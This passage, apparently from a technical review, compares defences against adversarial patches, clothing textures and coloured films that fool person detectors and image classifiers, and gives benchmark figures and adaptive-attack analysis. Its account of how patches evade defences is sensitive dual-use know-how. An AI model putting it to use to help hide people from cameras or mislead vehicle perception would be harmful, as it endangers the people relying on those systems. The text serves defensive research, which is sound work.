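Locating a patch accurately doesn't always restore the detector's performance. In the 2025 benchmark, NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet. A defence can mark a patch accurately and still leave enough of it to fool the detector, or mark too much and erase the person.

Naturalistic patches left AP for people above 70 with no defence, so defences had little lost AP to restore. The benchmark describes these patches as evading defences because AP rises so little when a defence is switched on. With PAD running, the GAN and DM-NAP patches left AP at 83.2 and 84.6, while the T-SEA and 2019 noise patches left it at 73.6 and 68.4, so an attacker facing PAD would still do better with a noise patch. Against NAPGuard, the DM-NAP patch (74.0) was about as damaging as the 2019 noise patch (74.4).

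PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In the benchmark's physical test, which used 540 frames of printed patches, several defences overtook PAD because it often mistook people for patches.

### Repainting the image

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, use a diffusion model to repaint the image, on the assumption that a model trained on ordinary photographs will replace a patch with something harmless. The model needs no examples of patches. The method, DisPatch, works as follows:

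1. The program scales the image to 512 × 512 pixels and divides it into a grid of 32 × 32 cells, coloured in imagination like a chessboard.
2. The diffusion model repaints all the black cells, using the white ones as context, and separately repaints all the white cells, using the black ones. Together the repainted cells make a complete new image.
3. The program measures how much each pixel has changed and smooths the result.
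4. A clustering algorithm divides the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. The program keeps the repainted version of the first group and the original version of the second.

The clustering always produces two groups, even when the image contains no patch, so the defence can replace a clean area by mistake. This does limited harm, because the repainted area usually still looks like the original.

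Ma and colleagues trained noise patches and GAN patches against the detectors YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The table gives the average AP over the three, which was 93.9 with neither patch nor defence. The Jedi defence looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are.

| Defence | 2019 noise patch | GAN patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.5 | 76.6 |
| SAC | 62.0 | 76.1 |
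| Jedi | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| NutNet | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| PAD | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| DisPatch | 92.2 | 89.0 |

With no defence, the noise patch lowered the detectors' scores by about 38 points and the naturalistic GAN patch lowered them by about 17. With DisPatch, the losses were about 2 and 5 points, so the naturalistic patch became the stronger attack, as it also did with NutNet. A diffusion model may be less likely to change a picture of a dog than a square of static, and repainting the dog faithfully would preserve some of the patch's effect. The remaining damage is still small. An attacker who chooses the naturalistic patch over the noise patch loses about 21 points of strength against undefended cameras and gains only about three against DisPatch.

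DisPatch looks less effective on naturalistic patches under a stricter measure. With DisPatch, average recall, which is the share of people found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the boxes fit, rose only from 64.6% to 65.4% under the GAN patch, but from 56.9% to 68.1% under the noise patch. PAD reached 67.6% under the GAN patch. DisPatch apparently helps the detector find people again, but not locate them precisely.

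Ma and colleagues also tested printed patches, but only noise patches. Indoors, DisPatch cut the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 from 99% to 20%. They counted a person as hidden unless the detector was more than 90% confident, which makes the attack look stronger than it would at an ordinary threshold. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card. They recommend it for reviewing recorded video and acknowledge that it may be too slow for a self-driving car.

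### Training the detector on attacks

All the defences described so far alter the image before the detector processes it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*PBCAT*, 2025) instead alter the detector, using adversarial training. At each training step, the program attacks the current detector, then adjusts it to give the right answers despite the attack.

PBCAT combines a strong attack on part of an object with a faint one on the whole image. It chooses a random square inside the object's bounding box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half where changes would most reduce the detector's accuracy. It then alters those squares by up to 64 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and the whole image by up to 4. Only half of the objects get a patch, so that the detector can still find ordinary ones.

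After training on square patches alone, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 35.4 under a noise patch, no better than an ordinary detector. Adding the faint changes raised the AP to 72.8, and choosing the most vulnerable squares raised it to 77.6. Li and colleagues suggest that training on small patches alone leaves the detector unprepared for attacks that cover a larger area.

None of these training patterns looks like a dog or a flower, so naturalistic patches test whether the protection carries over. An appendix to *PBCAT* reports that GAN patches left an ordinary Faster R-CNN with an AP of 54.4 and the PBCAT version with 86.3. For T-SEA noise patches, the scores were 31.7 and 90.9. As with DisPatch, the naturalistic patch was weaker without the defence and slightly stronger with it. However, both sets of patches were trained against the ordinary detector, so this test doesn't show how effective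 a naturalistic patch trained against PBCAT could be.

Training with PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary photographs only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. But it requires a starting network that has already undergone adversarial training, and none was available for the YOLO family. Li and colleagues therefore didn't test PBCAT on YOLO, the main target of most naturalistic patches.

### Attackers who know the defence

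In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows which defence a camera uses and trains a patch to defeat the defence and the detector together. Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN this way. AdvCaT covers the clothes, like the garish AdvTexture, but imitates ordinary camouflage cloth, so it is the closest attack in this test to a naturalistic one. The table gives AP for people, so higher scores are better for the defender.

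| Defence | No attack | Noise patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training on faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The first column comes from the INRIA photographs, and the clothing tests use computer-generated people. NAPGuard, which looked nearly perfect on the patches in GAP, recovered less than ten points against a noise patch trained to evade it. All the defences that search the image for patches were almost useless against clothing, because they were built to find a compact patch rather than a pattern covering the whole body. Only detectors with adversarial training still detected a good share of the people. The natural-looking camouflage was slightly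 more effective than the garish pattern against detectors trained with PBCAT, but less effective against those trained on faint changes alone, so neither look was consistently better.

PBCAT's protection also varies between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer, AP was 56.8 under AdvCaT but only 16.8 under AdvTexture, while on FCOS it was 26.0 under AdvCaT and 55.1 under AdvTexture.

Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch against an adaptive naturalistic patch. They added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards patches the diffusion model leaves unchanged. As they raised the term's weight, DisPatch marked less of the patch, but the patch also became less effective. YOLOv3's AP rose from 70.7 to 82.6 without the defence and from 84.0 to 86.8 with it. For the noise patch, fooling the detector and staying unchanged by the diffusion model required opposite changes to the pixels at almost every training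 step.

This is encouraging, but a harder test is possible. Their attacker tried to fool the undefended detector and, separately, to survive repainting. A more direct attack would optimise the detector's confidence on the repaired image. The diffusion model's randomness and the clustering step make the gradient hard to compute, but an attacker can estimate it by trial, as Lapid and colleagues did when they attacked detectors using only their outputs.

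The same doubt applies to the 2025 benchmark's finding that PAD stayed fairly robust to adaptive attacks while SAC was easily defeated. The benchmark attributes PAD's resistance to the complexity of its segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to use. This hinders gradient-based searches but doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds. The benchmark gives a more reassuring explanation for Jedi, which is that patches with low enough entropy to escape it tend to be weak. But naturalistic patches already have less of the entropy that Jedi detects, and the table from Ma and colleagues shows no advantage for Jedi against them.

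Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine both approaches. Their method, ASD, first looks for unusually strong detail at several scales. It does so with a wavelet transform, which compares neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring averages, and so on. For a block of four pixels with values $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, one of the comparisons is

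$$D = \frac{a - b - c + d}{2}$$

A flat block gives 0, while a two-by-two checkerboard with 200 and 100 in the top row and 100 and 200 in the bottom row gives 100. The program blurs every area where this value exceeds a threshold at any scale, then passes the image to an adversarially trained detector. To escape the blur, an attacker has to make the pattern fainter, but the detector has been trained to withstand faint patterns.

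Against adaptive attacks, Zhang and colleagues report that their defence, ASD, achieved an average precision (AP) 21.73 points higher than earlier defences. In their analysis, a noise patch and a garish texture had much stronger detail than ordinary image areas at five of six scales. This supports using frequency as a cue for those attacks, but the analysis included no naturalistic patches, so it doesn't settle the dispute about why they are hard to find. A pattern also moves into a different frequency band as its wearer walks away from the camera, which complicates any rule about fine detail and is partly why ASD combines results across scales.

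*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeatedly hardened YOLOv10 against patches, then trained new patches against the hardened version. The later patches did more damage than the first ones. The hardened detectors also improved, but against still newer patches they recovered only part of the performance they had with a plain grey patch.

Certified defences can break this cycle because they guarantee detection under any pattern, natural or not, within stated limits. One such defence, ObjectSeeker, covers parts of the image in turn and combines the results. Its guarantee holds only for a limited number and size of patches, and it does less well in ordinary tests. In the 2025 benchmark, YOLOv3 under a single T-SEA patch had an AP of 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. Ma and colleagues broke ObjectSeeker's assumption of a single patch by putting one on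 every person in the image, and ObjectSeeker's AP under the GAN patch fell below that of an undefended detector.

### Retraining against coloured films

A coloured film has no edges within the image, so a patch detector has nothing to outline. Repainting would probably fail too, because a diffusion model that fills in part of a magenta image from the rest will tend to paint it magenta.

Hu and Shi tried adversarial training as a defence. They retrained ResNet50 on the 1.35 million tinted images from their colour test, and the retrained model then labelled more than 95% of them correctly.

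The 95% figure is suspiciously high. Before retraining, ResNet50 labelled only 85.83% of the same photographs correctly without a film, and a film can only make a photograph harder to recognise. The most likely explanation is that the network memorised the photographs. Hu and Shi describe no separate set of test photographs, so although the result is good evidence that the network can fit tinted images, it is weak evidence that it would recognise a new object through a film.

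The text of their paper does not report the retrained network's accuracy on untinted photographs, although adversarial training often lowers it. It also does not describe a test on colours or opacities outside the training set, although an attacker can choose both. A convincing test would use new photographs, new colours and several opacities, and run the genetic algorithm again on the retrained network.

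Correcting the colours before classification might work without any retraining. A program that knows the film's colour $c$ and opacity $I$ can reverse an ordinary blend and recover the original pixel $x$ from the tinted pixel $x'$:

$$x = \frac{x' - Ic}{1-I}$$

Under a magenta film of opacity 0.4, a grass-green pixel with red, green and blue levels of 81, 141 and 61 becomes 151, 85 and 139. Subtracting 102 from the red and blue levels and dividing all three by 0.6 gives 82, 142 and 62, each within one level of the original. The division increases any noise in the image by two-thirds, and the program has to estimate the film's colour and opacity from the picture.

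Ordinary white balance is cruder, because it only multiplies each colour channel by a constant. Under this simulated film, making white objects white again leaves black ones purple. White balance would do better with real tinted plastic that only absorbs light, unless the plastic blocks one colour almost completely, because such plastic also multiplies each channel by a constant. Removing the tint would be worthwhile even if the picture stayed faded, since grey films did far less damage than magenta ones in Hu and Shi's digital test. But their attack succeeded in most of the physical photographs, despite the automatic colour correction that phones normally apply.

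Software could also check for the film. The tint stays the same while the scene changes, so the software could compare the average colour of recent images with the camera's history or with images from a second camera nearby. The magenta film would shift a scene that averages mid-grey to red, green and blue levels of about 179, 77 and 179, which is easy to detect. Sunsets, tunnels and coloured street lighting would cause some false alarms. A fainter film might go undetected, but it would also fool the classifier less often.
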